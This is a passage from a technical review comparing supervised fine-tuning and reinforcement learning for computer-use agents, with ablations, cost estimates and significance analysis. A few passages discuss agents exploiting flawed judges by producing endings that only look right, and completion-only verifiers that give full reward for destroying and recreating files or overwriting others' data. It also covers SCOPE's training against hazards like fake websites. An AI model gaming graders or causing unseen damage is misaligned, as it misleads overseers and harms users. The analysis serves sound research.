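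It is unclear why the correction would help that much. It replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers and keeps their order, so the policy that earns the most corrected reward is essentially the one that earns the most raw reward. In GRPO, the correction would have no effect, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. If two of eight attempts pass, their advantage is +1.73 whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1.17 and −0.5. In PPO, the correction makes the differences between rewards larger, which can act like a higher learning rate. The gains could come from that or from chance, and a run with raw rewards and a higher learning rate would help distinguish the two.

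The same reasoning may explain more simply why UI-TARS-2 could learn from a flawed judge. If the judge's errors are random, real successes still receive higher rewards on average than real failures. In the example, the average reward gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so learning is slower and noisier but still moves in the right direction.

Judge errors that the agent can cause are more dangerous. If a judge passes any attempt whose final screen looks right, RL will make such endings more common. The false-positive rate will then rise during training, and a correction based on the old rate won't account for the increase. The researchers recognise that error rates may shift as the agent improves. Measuring them again during training would at least reveal the problem.

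### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

With GRPO, the agent learns only from groups of attempts with mixed results, so tasks that it always or never completes waste machine time. Many attempts at tasks that are merely easy or hard are also wasted. If the agent has a 90% chance of completing a task, all the attempts in a group of eight succeed 43% of the time.

SCALECUA's solution, Frontier Sampling, favours tasks that the agent currently completes about half the time. It keeps a running estimate p̂ of the success rate on each task. After each group of attempts, the new estimate is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the latest success rate. The chance of choosing a task is proportional to a weight that follows a bell curve around 50%:

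w = exp(−(p̂ − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.25²))

| Success rate | Chance that all eight attempts have the same result | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.8% | 1.00 |
| 25% or 75% | 10% | 0.61 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 0.28 |
| 0% or 100% | 100% | 0.14 |

If the agent solves a task with an estimate of 50% in all eight attempts, the estimate rises to 60%. After two more groups of eight successes, it reaches 74%. By then the task's weight has fallen to 0.62, and the system moves on to harder tasks. The system also draws a fifth of each batch at random from tasks outside the favoured group, to detect when the agent can now solve a task that used to be too hard.

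Without Frontier Sampling, SCALECUA's final OSWorld score was 63.7% instead of 68.7%. Kang and colleagues use a simpler method, which runs the attempts and then discards any group with identical scores. This keeps useless groups out of the update but doesn't save the desktop time used to run them.

### What live practice costs

An average attempt in SCALECUA takes nine minutes. Each training round uses 32 tasks with eight attempts each, or about 38 hours of desktop time, so a full run of 1,000 rounds would take more than four years on a single desktop. Lv and colleagues finish in about eight days by running up to 600 desktops at once, alongside 64 high-end GPUs. ByteDance's cluster for UI-TARS-2 has several thousand virtual machines. SFT needs live machines only to collect demonstrations, and developers can reuse the demonstrations for any number of models.

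Attempts also vary in length, and if training waits for the slowest one, most of the hardware sits idle. ByteDance starts each update as soon as enough attempts have finished and leaves the others running for a later round. A long attempt may therefore come partly from an older version of the model.

Screenshots add further computation because each one takes up many tokens, and a 47-step attempt produces dozens of them. Developers can train on the whole attempt as one long sequence, but this slows the model down as it acts. They can instead make each step a separate training example with only the latest screenshot, but the resulting 47 examples repeat much of the same text.

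SCALECUA uses a compromise called Visual Context Segmentation. When the agent's history reaches ten screenshots, the system saves that stretch as one training example, removes the five oldest screenshots but keeps the text, and lets the agent continue. A 47-step attempt becomes about nine examples, and the model still trains on each action only once. Compared with one example per step, this cut the time per training round from 750 to 265 seconds. Nearly all of the saving came from the model's calculations on the GPUs, so the desktops run no faster. In the main OSWorld runs, a round took 672 seconds on average.

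The number of screenshots also affects how well the agent works. Lv and colleagues gave it eight attempts at saving a set of open blog articles as PDFs named after their titles. With a window of five screenshots, it succeeded seven times. It failed every time with one screenshot, because it did not rename the files, and with eight or more, because it got stuck repeating actions.

RL can also reduce the amount of live interaction each attempt needs. In CUA-Gym, the agent learned to issue several actions at once when the result was predictable, such as clicking File, Export and PDF in a row. Its attempts became 33–45% shorter with no loss of performance. The developers did not reward this directly, but attempts that finish within the step limit score better than those that don't.

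### What a completion reward leaves out

A verifier that inspects only the final state gives a careful attempt and a reckless one the same score if both end in the same state. Wang, Lu and colleagues note that an agent could destroy a file, recreate it, and earn the same reward as for a clean edit. The timesheet verifier has a similar gap. Kang and colleagues confirmed that changing unrelated cells leaves its score at 1. This prevents unfair failures, but it also means that an agent could overwrite someone else's figures and still get full marks.

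Kang and colleagues built an agent called SCOPE to complete tasks safely. They took ordinary tasks and added hazards, such as a fake copy of the website the agent needs. A detector checks for forbidden behaviour at every step, because an agent might type into the fake site and leave no trace of having done so. An attempt gets credit only if it completes the task and never triggers the detector.

The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 2,199 ordinary demonstrations, 460 in which the agent avoids a hazard and finishes the task, and 81 in which it refuses. They then ran RL on 961 ordinary tasks, with no reward for safety. They measured task completion on OSWorld and safety on OS-BLIND, a set of 300 tasks with innocent-looking instructions that can lead to harm. The attack-avoidance rate is the share of those 300 tasks in which the harm did not happen. They released the supervised model as *SCOPE SFT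 9B* and the RL model as *SCOPE-RL-9B*.

| Model | OSWorld success | Attack avoidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| SFT on ordinary demonstrations only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| SFT on all three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| SFT on all three kinds, then RL | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Learning to complete tasks did almost nothing for safety, and much stronger agents show the same pattern. Qwen3.7-Plus, which supplied the demonstrations of ordinary tasks, completes 73.3% of OSWorld but avoids only 5.0% of the attacks. The 81 refusals accounted for most of the improvement in avoidance, which fell to 13.0% without them. Replacing the hazard demonstrations with extra refusals kept avoidance at 66.7% but lowered OSWorld success to 43.2%, perhaps because the agent stopped too readily.

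The avoidance figures probably overstate how safely the agent works, because the agent gets the same credit for finishing a task safely, refusing it, or failing before any harm could occur.

RL raised the agent's OSWorld success by 4.5 points and lowered its attack avoidance by 2 points. The drop amounts to only six tasks, so it may be chance, but a longer run with no reward for safety could lower avoidance further. Almost all of the agent's attack avoidance came from the supervised stage, and this contribution does not show up in its OSWorld scores.

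## What each stage adds in published ablations

Separating the effects of SFT and RL requires three scores for one model on the same test: before any agent training, after SFT and after RL. Few developers publish all three. Lai and colleagues report them for ComputerRL, Yang and colleagues for OS-Helix, and Kang and colleagues for SCOPE, an agent trained to avoid hazards. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports them for a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, trained for desktops, browsers and phones. ByteDance gives scores for UI-TARS-2 before and after RL but none for the model before agent training. Lv and colleagues give scores for SCALECUA's starting model and for the finished agent.

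The table gives success rates in percent and gains in percentage points. A dash marks a missing score or a gain that can't be calculated without one.

| Starting model | Test | Untrained | After SFT | After RL | SFT added | RL added | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | OSWorld | 15.2 | 31.9 | 45.8 | +16.7 | +13.9 | Lai and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-27B | OSWorld-Verified | 46.5 | 62.8 | 66.4 | +16.3 | +3.7 | Yang and colleagues |
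| Qwen3.5-9B | OSWorld | 41.8 | 49.7 | 54.2 | +7.9 | +4.5 | Kang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 128 web tasks | 14.8 | 60.0 | 72.8 | +45.2 | +12.8 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 332 OSWorld tasks | 27.1 | 44.8 | – | +17.7 | – | Zhou and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 117 OSWorld office tasks | – | 32.8 | 38.6 | – | +5.8 | Zhou and colleagues |
| UI-TARS-2's base model | OSWorld | – | 43.0 | 47.5 | – | +4.5 | ByteDance |
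| UI-TARS-2's base model | AndroidWorld | – | 64.6 | 73.3 | – | +8.7 | ByteDance |
| UI-TARS-2's base model | Online-Mind2Web | – | 83.7 | 88.2 | – | +4.5 | ByteDance |
| Qwen3.5-9B | OSWorld | 43.9 | – | 68.7 | – | – | Lv and colleagues |

SFT added more points than RL in all four complete rows. RL's share of the total gain was 19% for OS-Helix, 22% for CUA-Lite's web agent, 36% for SCOPE and 45% for ComputerRL. RL raised the score in every row that allows a before-and-after comparison, but developers are more likely to publish a run that worked. Two of these teams mention RL runs that did not work, a standard GSPO run by Yang and colleagues and an early attempt by Zhou and colleagues.

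### Relative and absolute gains

ByteDance writes that RL improved UI-TARS-2 by "nearly 10.5%" on OSWorld and "over 8.7%" on AndroidWorld, but the first figure is a relative gain and the second is in percentage points. The OSWorld score rose by 4.5 points, or 10.5% of the earlier score, and the AndroidWorld score rose by 8.7 points, or 13.5%. AndroidWorld therefore improved more by either measure.

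The abstract of the OS-Helix paper is easy to misread in a similar way. It reports a 35.0% improvement for the SFT model and adds that the RL model "further improves by 42.9%". Both percentages are relative to the untrained model's score of 46.50%, so the 42.9% includes the gain from SFT. Relative to the SFT model, RL improved the score by 5.9%.

ComputerRL reports that its best agent reached 48.9% on OSWorld "with 66% performance gain from RL". That agent started from GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which reads screenshots. The ablation in the table used Qwen2.5-14B, a text-only model that receives a list of the elements on the screen, and RL raised its score by 44% in relative terms. If the 66% is also relative to the SFT score, the GLM model scored about 29.5% after SFT and gained about 19.4 points from RL, which is about 40% of its final score rather than two thirds. SFT would then have added more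 than RL only if the untrained GLM model scored below about 10%. The paper does not list the untrained score, so the 66% is compatible with the ablation.

The stages can also be compared by the share of remaining failures each one removed. A five-point gain halves the failures if the success rate starts at 90%, but removes only about 6% of them if it starts at 10%. In the ComputerRL ablation, SFT removed 19.7% of the untrained model's failures and RL removed 20.4% of the rest, so RL did slightly more by this measure, although it added fewer percentage points. In OS-Helix, SFT contributed more by both measures, removing 30% of the failures, while RL removed 10% of the rest.

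### Missing baselines

The UI-TARS-2 results don't include an untrained score, so readers may compare it with the previous release instead. UI-TARS-1.5 scored 42.5% on OSWorld, 64.2% on AndroidWorld and 75.8% on Online-Mind2Web. UI-TARS-2 improved on those scores by 5.0, 9.1 and 12.4 points. Its last round of RL accounts for 4.5, 8.7 and 4.5 of these points, so RL seems to have produced nearly all of the improvement on OSWorld and AndroidWorld.

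That conclusion would be wrong, because the SFT stage did not start from UI-TARS-1.5. ByteDance started from a different and probably less specialised model, and further pre-training and SFT had to bring it up to the level UI-TARS-1.5 had reached after RL. The gap between the two releases does not reflect that work. Earlier rounds of RL had also contributed to the SFT scores through the data flywheel.

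SCALECUA has the opposite gap. Lv and colleagues measured 43.9% for the untrained Qwen3.5-9B and 68.7% for the finished agent, a rise of 24.8 points. They quote a gain of 26.9 points, using the model developer's figure of 41.8% as the baseline. Their ablation removes components of the pipeline instead of whole stages. The final score fell to 62.2% without Visual Context Segmentation and to 63.7% without Frontier Sampling. These choices within RL were therefore worth 6.5 and 5.0 points, each more than RL as a whole added in OS-Helix.

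The paper describes SCALECUA's first stage only as training the base model on the initial pool of generated tasks. If that stage relied mainly on the agent's own attempts, SCALECUA would be the best evidence that RL can produce a large gain with little imitation. The same pipeline raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking from 33.9% to 67.7%. Training narrowed the gap between the two Qwen models from about eight points to one.

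Published results for several other well-known agents give even less evidence of what each stage adds. Lv and colleagues list DART-GUI-7B, which its developers trained with online RL, at 42.1% on OSWorld. Yang and colleagues give only one score for UI-Mate-27B, 66.2% on WindowsAgentArena. They also list EvoCUA-1.5-32B at 63.2% on OSWorld, 6.5 points above the original EvoCUA-32B. The later version uses a step-level RL algorithm that the original lacked, but a new release can also bring new demonstrations, tasks and settings, so the two final scores don't show how much of the gain came from RL.

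The result for ARPO, an RL method that saves earlier successes and reuses them in training, comes closer to a controlled test. In the comparison by Lai and colleagues, ARPO raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 26.9% to 29.9% on OSWorld. However, ByteDance had already trained the starting model with RL, so the three-point gain reflects additional RL and doesn't show what RL adds to a purely supervised model.

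### A nearly even split in ComputerRL

In ComputerRL, the agent scored 31.9% after SFT, 42.0% after the first phase of RL, and 41.5% after the Entropulse round of SFT. Its final score was 45.8%.

Initial SFT supplied 16.7 of the 30.6 points, or 55%. The table's RL share covers everything after that, including the Entropulse round. If that round, which lowered the score by 0.5 points, counts as supervised training instead, the split becomes 16.2 points for SFT and 14.4 for RL.

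RL added more than twice as many points as SFT on tasks that involve several applications, the reverse of the pattern in the averages. SFT raised success on these tasks from 3.3% to 10.8%, and the later phases raised it to 27.2%. SFT added more in the other four groups of tasks. One possible explanation is that the closed models rarely completed multi-application tasks, which would have left few good examples in the filtered data. RL could still make the agent's occasional successes more common.

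This comparison may understate RL's contribution. Lai and colleagues ran SFT for three passes through the data but started RL from the model saved after the first pass, because its attempts were more varied. They don't specify which of the two models scored 31.9%. If the fully trained model did, and the earlier one scored lower, then RL added more than 13.9 points to the model it started from.

The choice of interface mattered about as much as either stage. In a separate test without additional training, GPT-4o completed 11.2% of the tasks with clicks and keystrokes alone and 26.2% when it could also call ready-made functions for each application. All the models in the training ablation had those functions, so anyone comparing one of them with an agent limited to clicks and keystrokes would mistake this 15-point advantage for an effect of training.

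### OS-Helix and the two-by-two test

In every row of the main table, SFT comes before RL, so the table can't show what RL would add alone. Yang and colleagues tested all four combinations of SFT and RL on Qwen3.5-27B, and the model could use both clicking and code in every test.

| | Without RL | With RL | RL added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without SFT | 46.50% | 48.20% | +1.70 |
| With SFT | 62.75% | 66.44% | +3.69 |
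| SFT added | +16.25 | +18.24 | |

SFT raised the score by 16 to 18 points whether or not RL followed. RL added 1.70 points on its own and 3.69 after SFT. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

66.44 − 62.75 − 48.20 + 46.50 = 1.99

A positive interaction means that each stage adds more when the other is present, whereas zero would mean that the stages work independently. Averaging each stage's effect with and without the other gives 17.2 points for SFT and 2.7 for RL, out of a total of 19.9. SFT's larger contribution in this experiment therefore doesn't come from the order of the stages.

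The interaction is weak evidence because it combines four scores, each with its own error, and a two-point difference is only about seven tasks. If RL needs SFT first, as is usually argued, the interaction should be large, because RL would add nothing alone and a lot after SFT. RL did add almost nothing alone here, but its gain after SFT was only modest.

The experiment probably understates what RL can do without SFT. To build the pool of RL tasks, Yang and colleagues had the SFT model attempt candidates and kept those that were moderately difficult for it. Many of these tasks would have been too hard for the untrained model, which scored 16 points lower on OSWorld. Sampling by difficulty during RL can't correct for this, because it only chooses among tasks already in the pool. A fairer test would select a separate pool for the untrained model.

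The training settings may also have been too cautious for a model that had to discover new behaviour. Yang and colleagues describe them as relatively conservative and attribute the limited number of training steps to a shortage of computing power. The agent sampled its attempts at a temperature of 0.5, which makes them less varied than the 0.8 used in both ComputerRL and SCALECUA. SCALECUA also used a learning rate three times as high.

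SFT and RL improved different parts of the benchmark. The task counts here are estimates based on the published percentages and the number of tasks in each group. SFT enabled the agent to complete about 59 more tasks, including about 39 in office software and 15 that involved several applications. RL lost about five tasks in those two groups but added about 18 in the others, for a net gain of 13. RL's largest improvement was 23.1 points on GIMP (an image editor) and VS Code (a code editor), though this is only about 11 tasks because the group has 49. RL also raised success by 7.6 points on operating-system tasks and 6.7 points on browser, email and media player tasks.

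This is almost the reverse of ComputerRL, where RL helped most on tasks that span several applications. OS-Helix had only a prototype system for generating such tasks, so the agent had few to practise on during RL. That can't be the full explanation, because the demonstrations came from the same generated tasks and still improved performance on multi-application work. The agent may have learned from the teacher how to move files and information between programs in general, but may have needed practice in a particular program to improve further through RL.

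### How the teacher and the tasks change the split

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on successful demonstrations by GPT-5.5, then trained it further with GRPO. They used about 5,000 demonstrations for the desktop, 2,000 for the web and 1,000 for phones. They ran the desktop tests on a lightweight copy of OSWorld's desktop that keeps the original tasks and verifiers. Its scores differ from the original's by an average of 2.7 points across 13 models.

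SFT raised the desktop score from 27.1% to 44.8%, the web score from 14.8% to 60.0% and the phone score from 13.9% to 26.8%. In these comparisons, the model wrote out its reasoning both before and after training. The paper's summary instead uses a baseline of the untrained model without reasoning, which scored 22.6% on the desktop and 4.4% on the web. The summary's desktop gain of 22.2 points therefore includes 4.5 points from turning reasoning on.

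Only the web results allow a direct comparison between the stages, because both stages were evaluated on the same 128 tasks. SFT added 45.2 points and RL added 12.8, but RL had two advantages. Its practice tasks came from the same set of 15 imitation websites as the test, while the SFT demonstrations came from a different collection. GPT-4.1 also judged both the practice attempts and the test. Some of the 12.8 points may reflect familiarity with those sites or with GPT-4.1's grading.

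For the desktop, Zhou and colleagues ran RL only on LibreOffice tasks and tested it on OSWorld's 117 LibreOffice tasks, where the score rose from 32.8% to 38.6%. The gain of 5.8 points is about seven tasks. If nothing else changed, it would raise the score on the 332 desktop tasks by only about two points, so the 5.8 points cannot be added to the SFT model's 44.8%. The phone results use a different scale, a reward with partial credit, which rose from 34.6 to 46.7 on 52 tasks. That increase is not comparable with the 12.9-point gain from SFT, which measures complete successes on 256 tasks.

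The benefit of RL can depend heavily on the practice tasks. In an earlier desktop run, Zhou and colleagues used tasks from SCALECUA, the same source as the demonstrations, and RL did not improve the score on held-out tasks. They suspect that SFT had already taught the model most of what it could learn from those tasks. RL produced the gain in the table after they switched to LibreOffice tasks from another generator.

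ComputerRL is a partial counterexample, because its RL tasks were a subset of those used for SFT and the first RL phase still added ten points. Its training was much longer, though, and its SFT model completed only 31.9% of OSWorld tasks, so the agent may have had more left to learn from familiar tasks.

The size of the SFT gain depends just as much on the teacher. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with the weaker Qwen3.5-27B, the desktop score after SFT fell from 44.8% to 35.4%, which cut the SFT gain from 17.7 points to 8.3. That 9.4-point difference is larger than most of the RL gains in the table. Much of GPT-5.5's advantage came from its written reasoning. When the demonstrations contained no reasoning, students scored 37.2% with GPT-5.5 as the teacher and 34.5% with Qwen3.5-27B.

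With the same starting model, a team could thus find that RL matters more than SFT if its teacher is weak, or the opposite if its teacher is strong, so neither result would describe the two methods in general.

### Which differences exceed the noise

The benchmarks are small enough for chance to matter. If a model has a success rate p on n tasks, the standard error of its score is approximately:

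SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 63% on 361 tasks has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. This measures how much the score would vary with different tasks of the same kind. Repeating the test on the same tasks usually produces less variation. Lv and colleagues tested their best agent four times and found a standard deviation of 0.7 points, but that figure is little help in predicting its score on another set of tasks.

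Two independent scores would each contribute an error of 2.5 points, giving their difference a standard error of about 3.6. The SFT and RL models attempt the same tasks, however, and many tasks are easy or hard for both. What matters is how many tasks change outcome. If RL gains g tasks and loses l, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √(g + l − (g − l)² / n) / n

Suppose RL lets an agent solve 43 new tasks but makes it fail 30 that it used to solve. The score rises by 13 tasks, or 3.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the agent gained 13 tasks and lost none, the rise would be the same, but the standard error would be about 1.0 point.

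Yang and colleagues use a paired bootstrap to account for chance in the choice of tasks. They draw 361 tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference between two models on them. They repeat this 100,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as a confidence interval. SFT adds 16.21 points, with an interval from 10.75 to 21.66, so the choice of tasks can't explain the gain.

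The paper reports a 3.68-point gain from RL with an interval from +0.93 to +8.33, but the lower limit is probably missing a minus sign. An interval of this kind should be nearly symmetric around the estimate, as the other three in the table are, but this one extends 2.75 points below the estimate and 4.65 above it. With a lower limit of −0.93, it would extend 4.61 points below. The main text also cites an interval only for a different measure, success within three attempts. If the sign is missing, the interval includes zero, and the single-attempt result is only suggestive evidence that RL helped.

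The gains for UI-TARS-2 are similar. If we treat the tests before and after RL as independent, each of its three improvements is between 1.2 and 1.6 standard errors, so any one of them could be due to chance. Together they amount to about 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that the last round of RL improved the agent overall.

It is harder to tell which stage added more than to tell whether each one helped, because both gains are calculated from the SFT score. SFT's gain is the SFT score minus the base model's score, and RL's gain is the final score minus the SFT score. If the SFT score is one point too high, SFT's gain is overstated by a point and RL's is understated by a point. The two gains are equal when the SFT score is halfway between the base and final scores, so the ranking is more secure the further the SFT score is from that midpoint.

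| Agent | Midpoint | Measured SFT score | Distance in points | Distance in tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ComputerRL | 30.5% | 31.9% | 1.4 | about 5 |
| SCOPE | 48.0% | 49.7% | 1.7 | about 6 |
| OS-Helix | 56.5% | 62.8% | 6.3 | about 23 |
| CUA-Lite, web | 43.8% | 60.0% | 16.2 | about 21 |

SFT clearly added more than RL in OS-Helix and on CUA-Lite's web tasks. In ComputerRL and SCOPE, different outcomes on five or six tasks would reverse the order, so those results are better read as a rough tie. The claim that SFT always contributes more than RL therefore has clear support in only two cases.

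These calculations don't account for randomness in training. A second RL run from the same SFT model would train on different attempts and could end several points higher or lower. To address this, Zhou and colleagues repeated each of their reported RL runs with five random seeds and averaged the scores. Most other results in the table appear to come from a single training run.

Reported scores for untrained models also vary. Lv and colleagues measured 43.9% for Qwen3.5-9B on OSWorld, while Zhou and colleagues measured 38.6% with their own software and a slightly smaller set of tasks. Within one project, the untrained Qwen3.5-4B scored between 14.9% and 27.1% on the desktop, depending on the size and number of screenshots it saw and whether it wrote out its reasoning. Testing the untrained model with poor settings makes SFT's contribution look larger, because SFT is the first stage.

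### Unequal data and computing budgets

The two stages almost never receive the same resources. The published settings allow a rough estimate of how many attempts each agent made during RL. The estimate for OS-Helix assumes that each of its 1,000 training steps was one update, with two updates per batch.

| Agent | Supervised data | Attempts during RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ComputerRL | 180,000 steps, three passes | about 184,000 |
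| OS-Helix | 31,000 desktop and 40,000 general samples, one pass | about 32,000 |
| CUA-Lite, web | 2,000 demonstrations, two passes | about 3,800 |

An attempt can contain dozens of steps, so ComputerRL's agent probably took well over a million steps during RL, compared with 180,000 in the demonstrations. OS-Helix used eight GPUs for SFT and 32 for RL, along with more than a hundred virtual desktops. Per unit of compute, SFT looks even better than it does on scores alone, but this leaves out the compute used by the teacher. The teacher had to attempt every task, and its own training took far more compute than either stage.

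As with CUA-Master, the unequal budgets also make it unclear whether RL was necessary for the gain from the RL stage. A control that kept training the SFT model on successful attempts at the RL tasks, until it had used the same resources as the RL model, would settle this, but none of the ablations in the main table includes one.

OS-Helix offers some indirect evidence of what each stage adds. Yang and colleagues trained the same starting model on two sets of demonstrations. It scored 60.61% after training on only 10,000 samples of clicking and coding, and 62.75% after training on the full set of about 31,000 desktop samples. If the two runs are otherwise comparable, the first 10,000 demonstrations added about 14 points and the remaining 21,000 added about two. RL then added 3.7 points.

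These differences are small enough that noise could reverse them, but they matter when deciding what to do after SFT. SFT produced most of OS-Helix's total gain, but for a developer who already has 31,000 good samples, doubling the demonstrations might add only another point or two. RL could then be the better choice, even though it contributes much less on average. That depends on how much live practice costs and whether a stronger teacher is available, since better demonstrations could raise the SFT score again.

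## Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities and carries over to unfamiliar tasks

An agent that scores higher after RL may have learned to do tasks it could not do before, or it may now finish reliably the tasks it used to finish only sometimes. If RL only makes occasional successes reliable, the SFT model limits which tasks the agent can do, and developers need better demonstrations or a stronger starting model to extend that range. Developers can't tell which case they have from a score based on one attempt per task, nor whether a gain would hold on software the agent never practised on.

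### Measuring ability with repeated attempts

The usual test for new abilities is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k independent attempts. If the model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, it has probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of solving it at least once.

Suppose an SFT model attempts 100 tasks. It completes 60 of them half the time and never completes the other 40, so its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@8 is just under 60%. RL then raises its success rate on the 60 tasks to 90%. Pass@1 rises to 54%, but pass@8 stays at about 60% because the model still never completes the other 40 tasks.

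RL could nearly double the small OpenCUA model's OSWorld score without adding any new ability, because the model solved nearly twice as many tasks at least once in 16 runs as it did in a single run.

Whether a model ever completes a task depends on how many attempts it gets. A language model gives almost any output some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually complete almost any task by chance. With 64 attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing every one. In practice, an ability counts as new if it did not appear in the attempts researchers ran before reinforcement learning.

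### The dispute over reasoning models

The debate over whether RL adds new abilities began with models that solve maths and programming problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before RL than after it. In another run, RL raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

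A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' scores. The team therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On a set of school maths problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 they checked. The RL model's less varied output explained only part of the gap. When the researchers made its answers as varied as the original's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's. They concluded that RL had made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but worse at finding some rarer ones.

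By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that had supervised training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, clearly outscored its base model at both small and large k. If computer-use agents behave the same way, new abilities come mainly from the demonstrations of models such as Claude, and RL makes those abilities dependable. But Yue and colleagues suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might let RL take agents past the base model's limits, because it gives them experiences they can't produce by reasoning alone.

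*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model if the training follows a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones. For example, suppose a task has two independent parts, and the agent completes each 5% of the time. It then completes the whole task 0.25% of the time and would probably fail every one of 64 attempts. If it practises each part separately until it succeeds 80% of the time, its success rate on the whole task rises to 64%. SCALECUA's method of splitting failed tasks into easier ones could work this way.

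In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on agents that use a search tool. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with SFT on 200 demonstrations and another with GRPO on the same 200 questions. They then gave the untrained model and both trained copies 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions that require two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The untrained model solved 77 at least once, the SFT model 73 and the RL model 81. With a single attempt, the untrained model solved 36.3% and the RL model 33.5%. The RL model took the lead only at around four attempts, the reverse of the earlier pattern.

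The study is small. The RL model solved five questions that the untrained model never did and failed one that the untrained model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. The comparison with SFT is stronger, because the RL model solved nine questions that the SFT model missed and missed only one that the SFT model solved. The SFT model's searches had also become much less varied, with about 15 distinct sequences per question, compared with about 45 for the RL model. These results are decent evidence that RL preserved more of the model's existing abilities than SFT did, but weak evidence that it added new ones. The SFT result may not apply to computer-use agents, because the researchers built the demonstrations from the dataset's answer annotations, and such demonstrations probably vary less than recordings of people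 or strong models.

### Three attempts at each desktop task

OS-Helix offers the closest comparable data for a computer-use agent. After RL, its pass@1 on OSWorld-Verified rose from 62.75% to 66.44% and its pass@3 from 70.88% to 76.44%. The 5.56-point rise in pass@3, about 20 tasks, has a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 8.97 points, so the choice of test tasks is unlikely to explain it. Yang and colleagues see the larger gain in pass@3 as a sign that RL did more than strengthen one preferred way of doing each task.

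Better reliability could produce the same pattern. A small rise in a task's success rate p raises its pass@3 by 3(1 − p)² times as much, which is more than 1 times as much when p is below about 42%. If RL raised the success rate on a group of tasks from 10% to 20% each, pass@1 would rise by 10 points and pass@3 by 22, even though the agent could already do all of them.

Three attempts are also too few to identify tasks that the SFT model can't do. If it completes a task 20% of the time, it has a 51% chance of failing all three attempts. The reasoning models' curves crossed only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so a lead at three attempts could still disappear. Giving both OS-Helix models 64 attempts at all 361 tasks would take about 46,000 attempts, more than the roughly 32,000 in the agent's entire RL training.

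### From zero on a browser game

ByteDance also trained UI-TARS-2 on small browser games, where progress from a very low starting point is easier to see. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* compares the SFT and RL models on 15 of them, giving scores as percentages of a human player's. The mean rose from 44.27 after SFT to 59.77 after RL. One puzzle, Infinity-Loop, accounts for 4.6 of those 15.5 points because its score rose from 24 to 93. Scores fell on three games, slightly on 2048 and Tiles-master but from 84.9 to 63.9 on Gem-11.

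On the game Free-the-key, RL raised the agent's score from 0 to 0.70, compared with a human score of 5.54. ByteDance describes such cases as learning from zero and as a real increase in the model's general ability to reason about games. That may be right, but an average of zero in testing doesn't mean that the SFT model could never score. An agent can't learn a game through RL if every attempt earns nothing, so it must have made some progress during training. This may have come from chance, or from skills it learned in other games or at easier levels, since ByteDance raised the difficulty gradually. Testing the SFT model hundreds of times on this game would help distinguish these explanations.

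On Gem-11 and Hex-frvr, another puzzle, training rewards levelled off, or dipped and recovered only slightly. ByteDance attributes this to the starting model's limited reasoning rather than to too little training, which fits the view that RL can't take a model far beyond its starting abilities. But poor credit assignment, among other causes, can also flatten a reward curve, and ByteDance lists better credit assignment as one possible remedy. The team could test its explanation by running the same RL on a stronger starting model.

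### The claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises

The agent was trained on all 15 games, so its results on them don't measure how well it handles unfamiliar tasks. The best-known claim about unfamiliar tasks comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They gave an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model some SFT, then trained one copy with more SFT and another with RL, using the same amount of computation for each.

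One task was to combine four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model gave compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. Other tests used new card colours and new cities. The table gives the scores in percent on these changed versions.

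| Change in the test | Before the split | After more SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Streets as text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Streets as images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Streets as images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

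Every score rose after RL and fell after SFT. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is so steep that the SFT model's answers had probably stopped depending on the written rules, and it kept answering with compass directions. The rule was always the same in its training data, so training did little to make its answers depend on the rule's wording. Demonstrations with several different rules might have prevented this.

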